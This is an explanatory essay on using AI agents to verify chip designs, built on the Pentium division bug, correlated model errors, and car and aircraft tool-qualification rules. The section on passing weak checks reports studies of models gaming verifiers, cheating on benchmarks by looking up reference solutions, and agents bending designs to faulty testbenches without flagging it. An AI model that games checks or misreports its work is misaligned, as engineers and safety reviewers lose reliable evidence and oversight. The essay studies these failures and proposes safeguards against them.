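The Pentium divided much as people do in long division, but in base four. At each step, it used the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. Gwennap explained in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* in December 1994 that a division could reach these entries only if the divisor began with one of five bit patterns followed by a string of ones, and then only for some dividends. On a faulty Pentium, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 returned 4,195,579 instead of the original number.

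Intel blamed the Pentium bug on a script that had failed to copy five entries into a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reaches a different conclusion, based on the pattern of transistors on the chip. The table lacked 16 entries, 11 of which had no effect, and the positions of the missing entries match a calculation that used the wrong boundary for the region of 2s. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected a mistake of this kind.

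Intel's tests revealed the Pentium's division error in mid-1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in calculations with prime numbers, traced them to the processor and wrote to computer magazines. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. It agreed to replace all of them in December, a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

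### What a clean run of tests can support

Suppose each test has a small chance *p* of exposing a fault. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%, which requires

*n* ≈ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 × 9 billion = 27 billion

random divisions at Intel's estimated failure rate. Nine billion divisions would give only a 63% chance.

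A finished Pentium could do 27 billion divisions in under four hours, based on Pratt's figure of 75 minutes for nine billion. Simulating them before manufacture takes far longer. Each division takes 34 clock cycles, so a simulator that runs a million cycles a second would need about 11 days. Simulating a whole processor could slow it to a thousand cycles a second, and it would then need 29 years.

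By the same arithmetic, if *n* random tests all pass, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million divisions without an error, that upper bound is about three in a million, which is 27,000 times the Pentium's actual rate. The bound applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests and to failures that the checker can detect.

The choice of inputs makes an enormous difference. The second row below uses an estimate that Gwennap reports, and the third uses one of Pratt's, which counts only errors of at least one part in a million:

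| Numbers divided | Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion |
| Divisor just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Integers below 100, each reduced by one millionth | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

An engineer who suspected an error in the table could have exposed the bug in seconds. But Pratt points out that people don't write tests for parts of a design that they believe no input can reach, and the missing entries would have looked unreachable. Random tests are more likely to find such a bug because they don't depend on that belief. A language model that reads the RTL and writes tests for the cases it classifies as possible could miss the same kind of bug.

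These limits also apply to claims about an AI verifier. If an agent caught all 950 mutants in DVBench, the benchmark of complete testbenches, we could conclude only that it probably misses fewer than about three in 1,000 faults of that kind. We would learn little about whether it catches more unusual faults, such as a wrong boundary in a division table.

### How far each difficulty holds

Rare faults matter because each chip repeats the same operations so often and so many copies are in use. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see one wrong result in 27,000 years. Across the four to five million faulty chips shipped, that rate still comes to between 150 and 185 wrong results a year. Gwennap calculated that an engineering program performing 100 million divisions a day would produce a wrong result about every three months.

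But most of those errors would have done no harm. They usually affected the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and *Intel's $475 million error* notes that Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. How much a rare fault matters depends on what the chip is for. A lost word in the 16-entry queue might spoil one pixel of a video or corrupt a bank transfer. Rarity also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can trigger a fault like the Pentium's every time once they know the right inputs.

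Some chip flaws can be patched or worked around after manufacture. The Pentium's microcode was permanently fixed in the chip, but Intel's next design, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load small corrections when the computer started. Intel has since used such patches for problems from security flaws to faulty voltages. The Pentium's division bug had a software remedy, which checked each divisor and scaled both the dividend and divisor by 7/8 if the divisor could trigger the bug. It slowed programs by less than 5% but helped only people who installed new versions of their software.

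A workaround needs software that can detect or avoid the conditions that trigger the bug. If the queue's producer is a program, its author can make it wait whenever the queue is full, which slows it somewhat. If the producer is another circuit on the same chip, there may be no software to change, and the company would then need a respin. Intel took about seven months to go from finding the division bug to shipping corrected chips in volume.

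Gwennap considered the lack of any warning the most worrying feature of the bug. Other hardware bugs are obvious, such as another Pentium bug that froze the whole processor when a program ran one particular instruction sequence. Silent errors are also common in ordinary software, but they are a particular problem for verification because a test that reports no errors looks the same whether the design is correct or the checker missed a bug. An agent that waits for an error message before correcting itself may therefore never get one.

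Specifications are often incomplete, even for small exercises. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) audited 236 problems from three hardware benchmarks and found 26 with defects that could change the verdict on a design. In eight, the description was incomplete or inconsistent, but the testbench accepted only one interpretation. In nine, the testbench contradicted the description. The other nine had unreliable testbenches, some of which rejected even the reference design.

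Engineers also work from incomplete specifications, but when they notice a gap, they can ask the architect what was intended. An agent could ask too, if it noticed the gap and its instructions allowed it to stop. An agent that must turn a specification into a finished testbench without asking has to guess, and the guess can pass unnoticed into everything it writes.

Finally, engineers judge progress by proxies that can be very weak, such as passed tests and coverage. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the testbenches of public chip projects and found that AI-written code that compiled passed them 95 to 97% of the time. The median testbench covered about 67% of its design and contained one assertion. On another public benchmark, 44.2% of the AI-written designs that passed every test failed formal verification, according to research that Li and colleagues cite.

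Coverage can still be a useful guide. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 write a reference model in Python and a set of test inputs, then used both to correct AI-written RTL. On one benchmark of 50 designs, 28.4% of those that passed these tests were wrong. After GPT-4 added inputs until they covered at least 85% of the lines in the reference model, the share fell to 7.6%. GPT-4 is now far out of date, but there is no obvious reason better coverage would stop helping newer models. Better coverage cannot help when the reference model itself is wrong, as it was for 6% of the designs in that benchmark.

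### When the design and the checker share a mistake

As the queue example showed, a reference model that leaves out the rule about simultaneous reads will match RTL that drops word 17. If one language model writes both, a single misreading is enough to cause this false pass, and more tests cannot reveal it, however well they cover the design.

Suppose instead that one AI model writes the RTL, another writes the reference model, and each misreads a given sentence of the specification 5% of the time. If their misreadings are independent, both misread it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Even then, they may misread it in different ways, and the resulting disagreement would reveal the problem. If they always make the same mistake at the same time, both are wrong 5% of the time, or 20 times as often, and they never disagree.

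A whole specification has many such sentences. If there are 100 and the misreadings are independent, there is a 78% chance that no mistake escapes in this way. If the misreadings always coincide, that chance falls to 0.6%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

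*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones when the two rates are equal. They measured this correlation on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. It averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Applied to the example, with 5% misreadings each, the formula gives:

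| Correlation | Both models misread the sentence | Only one does, so the comparison can catch it | Undetected mistakes expected in 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, independent | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.26, different families | 1.5% | 7.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.36, same family | 2.0% | 6.1% | 2.0 |
| 1, fully shared | 5% | 0% | 5 |

Choosing models from different families therefore helps only a little. In the experiments, it lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using more accurate models helps more. If two models from the same family each misread 2.5% of sentences instead of 5%, the chance that both misread the same one falls from 2.0% to 0.9%.

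More accurate models may also be more alike in the errors they still make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake.

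Neither experiment used hardware specifications, so the middle rows of the table are only illustrative. No one appears to have measured how often two models misread the same sentence of a chip specification in the same way. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can understand hardware they did not design, reports a related result. In its repair task, ten runs left defects in the design, and each missed one or both of the same two defects and no others. A team that repeated the task many times and compared the results could still have overlooked those two.

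Some mistakes do not carry over from a design to its checker. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote both a design and its testbench, and the testbench rejected the correct design because the model had miscalculated one expected value. The model found the error after several rounds of repair. Arithmetic and syntax errors are less likely to appear in the same form in both programs, so comparing the two usually exposes them.

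*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analysed 306 faulty designs and separated errors caused by poor knowledge of RTL from misreadings of the specification. This distinction may become more important as models improve. A model that knows too little about RTL could probably still write the same function correctly in Python, so a Python reference model would catch the error. A misreading would affect both the design and the reference model. Larger models and specialised training reduce the errors caused by poor RTL knowledge, so misreadings may make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even as the total falls. A checker written by the same model is least likely to catch these misreadings.

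### Passing a weak check

The previous examples involve ordinary mistakes, but a model trained to pass a check may also learn to exploit its gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) studied this with Dafny, a programming language whose built-in prover checks each program against a formal specification. A model received a reward when the prover accepted its program. Its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications without solving the intended problem.

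For example, a specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order without requiring it to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would then satisfy it, and the proof would be sound but as useless as a vacuous one. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs using the prover's messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was false.

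Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested whether models learn this behaviour from the checker itself. They gave models puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that distinguished the two, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, and a checker that looked only at whether each train had the right label accepted the list. Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule.

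GPT-5 and other models trained on automatically checked answers used this shortcut, while models without such training did not. The models that used it did so more often on harder puzzles and when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model in the same way, except that one had the weak checker and the other had a checker that renamed the trains. Only the copy with the weak checker learned the shortcut.

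Agents also find shortcuts in realistic software work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed their benchmark's tests. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work. The most common method was to look up the reference solution, often in the project's stored history. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed sharply between models:

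| Company | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The lower cheating rate in the latest models is encouraging, and it shows that more capable models do not have to cheat more. The comparison is rough, because the models did not all have the same access to project histories and the internet. GPT-6 Astra was found to cheat on none of 96 tasks, but by the same arithmetic as for the Pentium, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The judges were also language models, although they agreed with both human reviewers on all 31 sample runs on which the reviewers agreed with each other.

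No one appears to have published a comparable audit for hardware verification. The closest measurement comes from the nine benchmark problems whose testbench contradicts the description. A design can pass these only by departing from its specification. Li and colleagues ran several systems on them, including ACE-RTL, the NVIDIA agent described earlier, and MAGE, a group of agents that normally tests its designs as it writes them:

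| System | Could it see the benchmark's testbench? | Passed with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Passed with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | no | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| MAGE | no | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| MAGE | yes | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| ACE-RTL | yes | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Once the systems could see the testbench, they usually followed it instead of the description, more often when they used the stronger model. This need not be cheating, since an engineer who saw a failing test might also conclude that the description was out of date, but the engineer would be expected to mention the conflict. The experiment shows that hardware agents change a design to satisfy a wrong check, but not whether they would deliberately exploit one. The DeepSeek agent on DVBench came closer to weakening a check when it switched off some of the branch mispredictions that its reference model got wrong.

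### How verification agents fail

Several groups have begun to classify the failures of verification agents. The most informative counts come from *HWRE-Bench*, whose audit task requires agents to find defects and write a testbench that detects them. On one block, 29 runs failed, some in more than one way:

| Failure | Runs (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one of ten hidden mutants | 26 |
| Missed a variant of a defect already in the design | 12 |
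| Wrote a test that did not isolate the defect properly | 12 |
| Rejected the correct design | 4 |

Most of these testbenches were sound but incomplete. The behaviour they missed was usually in the specification but hard to reach with random inputs. An engineer would get no sign that a testbench had missed a mutant, but would quickly notice if it rejected a working design. Inadequate tests were also the main cause of failure on DVBench. Both analyses cover few agents, and the 29 runs come from a single block, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

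Other classifications describe how an agent goes wrong. In *Agentic AI for Chip Design Verification*, Marosok, Halm and colleagues name two causes of failure that get worse in large designs: misuse of individual tools and the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which a model overlooks information in the middle of a long input. For example, an agent could read a 200-page specification and miss the one sentence about simultaneous requests. They also list statements that the model never checks against a tool's output, and weak reasoning about time, which fits the off-by-one errors in AI-written assertions.

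*Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) groups 12 verification tasks by the reasoning that typically causes trouble. Six require the agent to trace a local symptom, such as a wrong counter, back to the code that produced it. Two depend on exactly when an assignment takes effect or a state changes. The other four involve failures that cross several layers, such as the stimulus, the memory settings and the way a simulation restarts. The groups overlap, and the researchers defined them only after the experiments. The groups are useful for choosing what to test but cannot show which kind of failure is most common in industry.

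### Stricter checks than most fields have

Much AI output in hardware can nevertheless be checked more strictly than it could be in most other fields. An equivalence checker can compare two circuits on every possible input, whereas no tool can compare an AI-written legal opinion with every possible case. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that simulators, solvers and formal engines can check a model's work independently of the model. A proof that a divider is correct covers every pair of operands, including the one in nine billion that would expose a rare error, so the odds of a test hitting that pair no longer matter.

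Li and colleagues' system first translates a circuit's description into a formal contract in Dafny. The language model then proposes one design decision at a time, and the system applies it only if Dafny proves that the design still satisfies the contract. In one example, a circuit must compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The model proposes replacing *a* with *a* − *b* whenever *a* is larger, and Dafny proves that this leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. If the model also requires the sum of the two numbers to fall in every cycle, Dafny rejects this with a counterexample in which *a* equals *b*, so the circuit has finished and the sum cannot fall further.

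This strictness had little downside on these small designs. The system solved 201 or 202 of the 210 problems without defects, depending on the model, while MAGE solved 202 or 203 without seeing the testbench. The proofs took only 4 to 13% of the combined running time of the language model and the solver. On the nine contradictory problems, none of the system's designs passed the testbench, because each design followed its contract.

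A language model still derives the contract from the description. Automatic checks can find contradictions in the contract, and another model compares it with the description, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that people have to confirm that it captures the intended requirements. When the researchers changed the descriptions to match the faulty testbenches, the system passed six of the nine contradictory problems, with a proof for each design.

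Such tools could easily have checked the Pentium's table. A program could compare all 2,048 entries with the mathematical limits almost instantly, and a proof assistant could check the argument that the limits are right. Pratt thought that proofs checked only by hand do more harm than good, because they make people less willing to pay for machine-checked proofs. But if the engineers had given the program the same wrong boundary that apparently produced the table, every entry would have matched.

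## What would make AI-produced verification evidence trustworthy?

An AI agent can write tests, run them and report that a block is ready for tapeout. That report is useful evidence only if the agent would have reported something else if the block were faulty. An agent that chooses the tests, writes the checker and decides what counts as a pass can report a faulty block as ready without intending to deceive. A team can reduce this risk by having tools and people outside the agent's control judge the evidence it produces. Safety rules for cars and aircraft already treat ordinary software tools in a similar way, although most guidance specific to AI tools is still in draft.

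### What the agent should not control

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) proposes letting the AI agent change the design, write tests and read any error message, while the team controls the requirements, the official checks, the runs that count and the rule for accepting a change. Wang tested the bookkeeping for this arrangement only on invented records, so nobody knows yet how many bugs it would catch.

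Coverage figures should come from the simulator's own report, not from the agent's summary. The official run also has to happen where the agent can't edit the report or force internal signals.

Checkers, assumptions and waivers need similar protection, but they sometimes contain mistakes. Wang would let the agent propose a correction, but would treat it as a new version of the requirements that someone else has to approve.

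Held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, help show whether it has solved the problem or only satisfied the visible checks. They become less useful once the agent learns why it failed them, because it can aim its next attempt at those tests. A team therefore needs some unused tests for the final decision.

Formal tools can supply evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever found the proof. When a solver concludes that no input violates a property, it can output a certificate listing the logical steps behind that conclusion. A separate program then checks the steps. Some of these checkers have themselves been formally verified, according to Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). However, a certificate does not show that the property matches the specification or that the solver was run on the current RTL.

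For that, the team needs a record that links each requirement to its evidence. Wang's format, applied to the 16-entry queue, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | a full queue accepts a word if a read in the same cycle frees an entry |
| Design | fingerprints of the RTL and its settings |
| Method | formal proof, with the tool's version and options |
| Assumptions | reset at the start; no limits on read or write requests |
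| Scope | input sequences of every length |
| Result | proved |
| Origin | the team's own server |
| Supporting files | proof certificate and log |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. Before an automatic gate accepts the record, it checks that the evidence is valid, fresh and authentic. A search of the first 100 cycles would not be valid here, because the requirement calls for a proof that covers runs of every length. If a designer later extends the queue to 32 entries, the old proof is still authentic but no longer fresh. A result that the agent typed in itself would not be authentic. The gate also must not count a timeout or a vacuous-proof warning as a pass.

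Keeping evidence up to date can take a lot of work, since a change may invalidate many earlier results. Wang illustrates this with invented numbers for a change that takes 20 units of time to write, 10 to coordinate and 70 to verify. An agent that writes 20 times faster cuts the total only from 100 to 81. Suppose dependency records, which take 4 units to maintain, let engineers skip the three quarters of verification that doesn't depend on the changed files. The total then falls to 32.5. If the change affects everything, the records save no time and the total rises to 85. This method is safe only if the records are complete, because a missing dependency would let an outdated proof still count as valid.

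### A coverage loop with separate data checks

*Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, October 2026) applies part of this separation to a small agent. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the RTL and one empty bin to target, and writes a test. A script runs the test, reads coverage from the simulation's exported report, and continues for up to eight rounds.

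| Design | Coverage before | Coverage after | Bins filled by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with separate write and read clocks | 91.7% | 100% | 3 |
| Serial-port transmitter | 88.9% | 100% | 2 |
| Bridge between two on-chip buses | 67.4% | 100% | 15 |

All 12 logged runs reached 100%, 10 of them within four rounds. One of the slower runs cost about $0.50. These figures leave out an unknown number of runs that started with notes from an earlier session and made no progress. Vedantam now clears the notes before each run.

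Two other programs check the data. One runs a fixed test with known inputs, and the other is a monitor that tracks the queue's signals and compares the data during whatever test is running. The monitor exposed a bug in Vedantam's own stimulus code, which timed some read requests by the write clock, although the queue reads on a separate, slower clock. The queue sometimes performed extra reads, and the data no longer matched. Vedantam had used this testbench for more than 50 days without noticing the bug. After the correction, 1,000 random runs produced no data errors.

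This is a good argument for checking data separately from coverage. But the monitor was attached only to the human-written testbench for the queue, not to the tests Claude wrote. The agent's loop does require zero data failures before it stops, but that count comes from the fixed test, which never uses Claude's inputs. A generated test could therefore break the interface's rules, fill its coverage bin and end the loop. Vedantam did attach the monitor by hand to one generated test, and all 463 comparisons passed, but one test is far too few to estimate how often the others are wrong.

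The coverage report is also not fully independent of Claude, because Claude's test contains the command that exports it. A test could therefore alter the result, though there is no sign that one did. Vedantam did not compare the agent with a baseline such as more random tests, which might have filled some of the same 20 bins.

### How much independence can a team buy?

A team can add independent checks in several ways, at very different prices:

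| Option | Main cost | Errors it can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model from another company | model fees | mistakes that only one model makes | misreadings that both models share |
| A reference model from an engineer who has not seen the RTL | days or weeks of skilled work | misreadings common among AI models | gaps in the specification, and misreadings that people also make |
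| Properties that the chip's architect writes | the time of someone in short supply | departures from what the architect intended | rules that the architect forgot or got wrong |
| Hidden mutants | one run of the tests per mutant, plus time to sort out harmless ones | missing tests and weak checkers | bugs unlike the mutants, and errors already in the original design |

The second model is the cheapest option, but it is better at catching arithmetic and syntax slips than at catching misreadings (see the previous section).

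A human-written reference model is much more useful if the engineer works only from the specification. An engineer who starts by correcting the AI's version may accept its interpretation of the specification without noticing. The architect's properties help where the specification is ambiguous, because the architect can say what it was supposed to mean.

Testing with hidden mutants takes mostly computing time. If a full set of tests takes 50 machine-hours, running it on 20 mutants takes 1,000. However, mutants measure whether a testbench detects departures from the original design. If the original is the faulty queue and the testbench contains the same mistake, it could catch all 20 mutants and still pass a queue that loses word 17.

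Small teams often can't afford a separate verification group. Wang suggests they at least make the official checks read-only for the agent, require approval for changes to those checks, and keep some tests hidden. These inexpensive steps protect against tampering and overfitting, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that was in the requirements from the start, so the most expensive human time is probably best spent on the requirements.

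### What car and aircraft rules require of tools

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires a team to classify every software tool it uses in safety-related work. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains that the team first decides whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or fail to detect one. If so, the team rates its confidence that another step would prevent or catch the error. High confidence puts the tool at level 1, which requires nothing further. Medium confidence puts it at level 2 and low confidence at level 3, and at both levels the team must qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it works properly for this use. The level depends on how the tool is used, so the same agent can have different levels in two projects.

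DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, grades hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. According to Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254*, a team has to assess every tool but qualify only some. It can avoid qualifying a tool by checking the output independently or by showing that the tool has a relevant history of correct results. Siemens (2023) writes that project teams have often cited these exceptions without sufficient evidence. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has since tightened them. Its *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) recommends that an independent check cover all the errors the tool could introduce or miss, and that a claimed history include enough data to be credible.

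### One test-writing agent under both standards

Suppose an agent writes the tests and checkers for the queue in a car's brake controller. It could leave out the simultaneous write and read, or write a checker that accepts the lost word, so an error in the agent could hide a fault in the chip. Its level under ISO 26262 then depends on what else the team does. An assessor might reason as follows:

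| Other checks on the queue | Confidence that they catch the agent's error | Level | Must the team qualify the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coverage report only | low | 3 | yes |
| An engineer reviews some of the tests | medium | 2 | yes |
| An engineer writes a property for each requirement, and a formal tool proves them all | high | 1 | no |

The last row depends on the engineer writing the properties without copying the agent's interpretation, and on the formal tool meeting the rules itself.

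The standard gives a team four ways to qualify a tool: rely on experience from past use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or choose one developed to a safety standard. For a language model, validation looks the most realistic, because a new model has little history and its supplier usually keeps much of the training confidential. The team could run the agent on designs with known faults. If its tests caught all of 300 representative faults, the team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of faults of that kind.

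That result would apply only to the version tested. Siemens rejects claims that a qualification covers all future versions, and an update to the model could change how the agent behaves on every design. The team would have to freeze the model, its instructions and its tools, then reassess them after each update.

If the same queue were in a flight-control computer, the FAA's text would fit this agent closely, although it dates from 2022. Under that text, a tool that generates tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been verified counts as a verification tool. At levels A and B, the team must then either check the agent's output independently, show that the agent has a credible history, or qualify it. At level C, a verification tool needs no qualification, but an agent that also edits the RTL counts as a design tool and is not exempt.

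The FAA also recommends reviewing every test case to confirm that it suits its requirement, and checking whether the tests together cover the requirements completely. If the agent writes 2,000 tests and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, which could easily cancel out the time saved in writing the tests.

Full qualification requires more paperwork. The FAA points to DO-330, the aviation supplement on software tools, as possible guidance. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-verification tool, lists what DO-330 requires, including a definition of the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. The same would apply to language models, which their suppliers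 update often.

### Guidance on AI tools in 2025 and 2026

The car industry's main document on AI safety, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A broader specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, is in preparation. Its scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and the draft of the part that covers software tools, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October.

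The clearest recent statement comes from a conference paper by Europe's aviation regulator. EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, EASA says the team should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing principle to AI, but the paper does not explain how to qualify a language model.

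Opinions differ on whether the old rules are sufficient. The consultancy Validas argues that teams can already apply ISO 26262 to AI agents used as tools. Another ELISA presentation from the June workshop notes that qualification assumes predictable behaviour, while AI results are probabilistic, and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. Both can be right, because an agent's unpredictability matters less if the team checks its output thoroughly. A team that wants to rely on the agent without such a check has little guidance.

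### Who should sign off?

The most cautious position is that engineers remain the final judges of everything AI produces. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) describes a systems engineering process in which a named person takes responsibility for every assertion, and notes that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools if qualified people verify the results. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) would let agents write assertions and test harnesses but not bypass timing, protocol or safety checks. The advantage is clear accountability. An engineer can also refuse to sign, or ask the architect what an ambiguous sentence means.

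The difficulty is the volume. Wang gives a simple condition for keeping up with it, which for human review becomes:

load = changes per day × share sent for review × hours per review ÷ reviewer hours per day

Suppose an agent proposes 40 changes a day, each change takes half an hour to review, and two engineers have six hours each for reviewing. The load, meaning the review hours needed divided by the hours available, is 20/12, or about 1.7. The queue grows whenever the load is above 1, in this case by 16 changes a day. The engineers then have to review faster, review less or slow the agent down.

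Reviewing faster is risky because people tend to trust automated systems too much. A 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Tan, found that both novices and experts overlook errors when they rely on automation, and that training alone does not prevent this. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, also cited by Tan, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These studies did not involve chip verification, but they suggest that a fluent explanation of a wrong test could make a reviewer less careful. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

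Review by exception reserves people's attention for what automatic checks cannot settle. Tan's framework separates work whose output needs only an automatic check from work that needs a person's decision and work that should not involve AI. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks and was accepted without further review. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same on a finer simulation grid, so the framework referred them to an engineer. This is a single case that Tan designed and ran, but it shows how a framework can hold back a favourable result when the supporting evidence is too weak.

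This approach misses wrong results that pass every check, because they never become exceptions. Teams can add random reviews, but these are better for estimating an error rate than for removing errors. Suppose 20 of the agent's 2,000 tests contain wrong expected values that no automatic check detects. A reviewer who examines 100 tests at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but will see only one on average. If the reviewer finds one, the other 19 remain unless the team searches further.

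The case for full autonomy is strongest when a machine can check the whole requirement. Engineers already rely on equivalence checkers to compare a netlist with its RTL, and repeating the comparison by hand would add delay and probably mistakes. Supporters could argue that as agents improve, machines will be able to fully check more decisions, and that tired reviewers are a poor safeguard. Vendors already call some of their agents fully autonomous, though they still offer approval steps. Before removing those steps for a new block, a team would need evidence that the agent misses no more bugs than the team's engineers do, and vendors have not published any.

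A team can choose different positions within the same chip. For the queue, it could accept the equivalence checker's result on the netlist without review, and send the engineer only the proofs that fail or time out. But someone who knows the specification should decide on waivers, because a correct proof that a bin is unreachable can hide a bug, as it did in the faulty queue.
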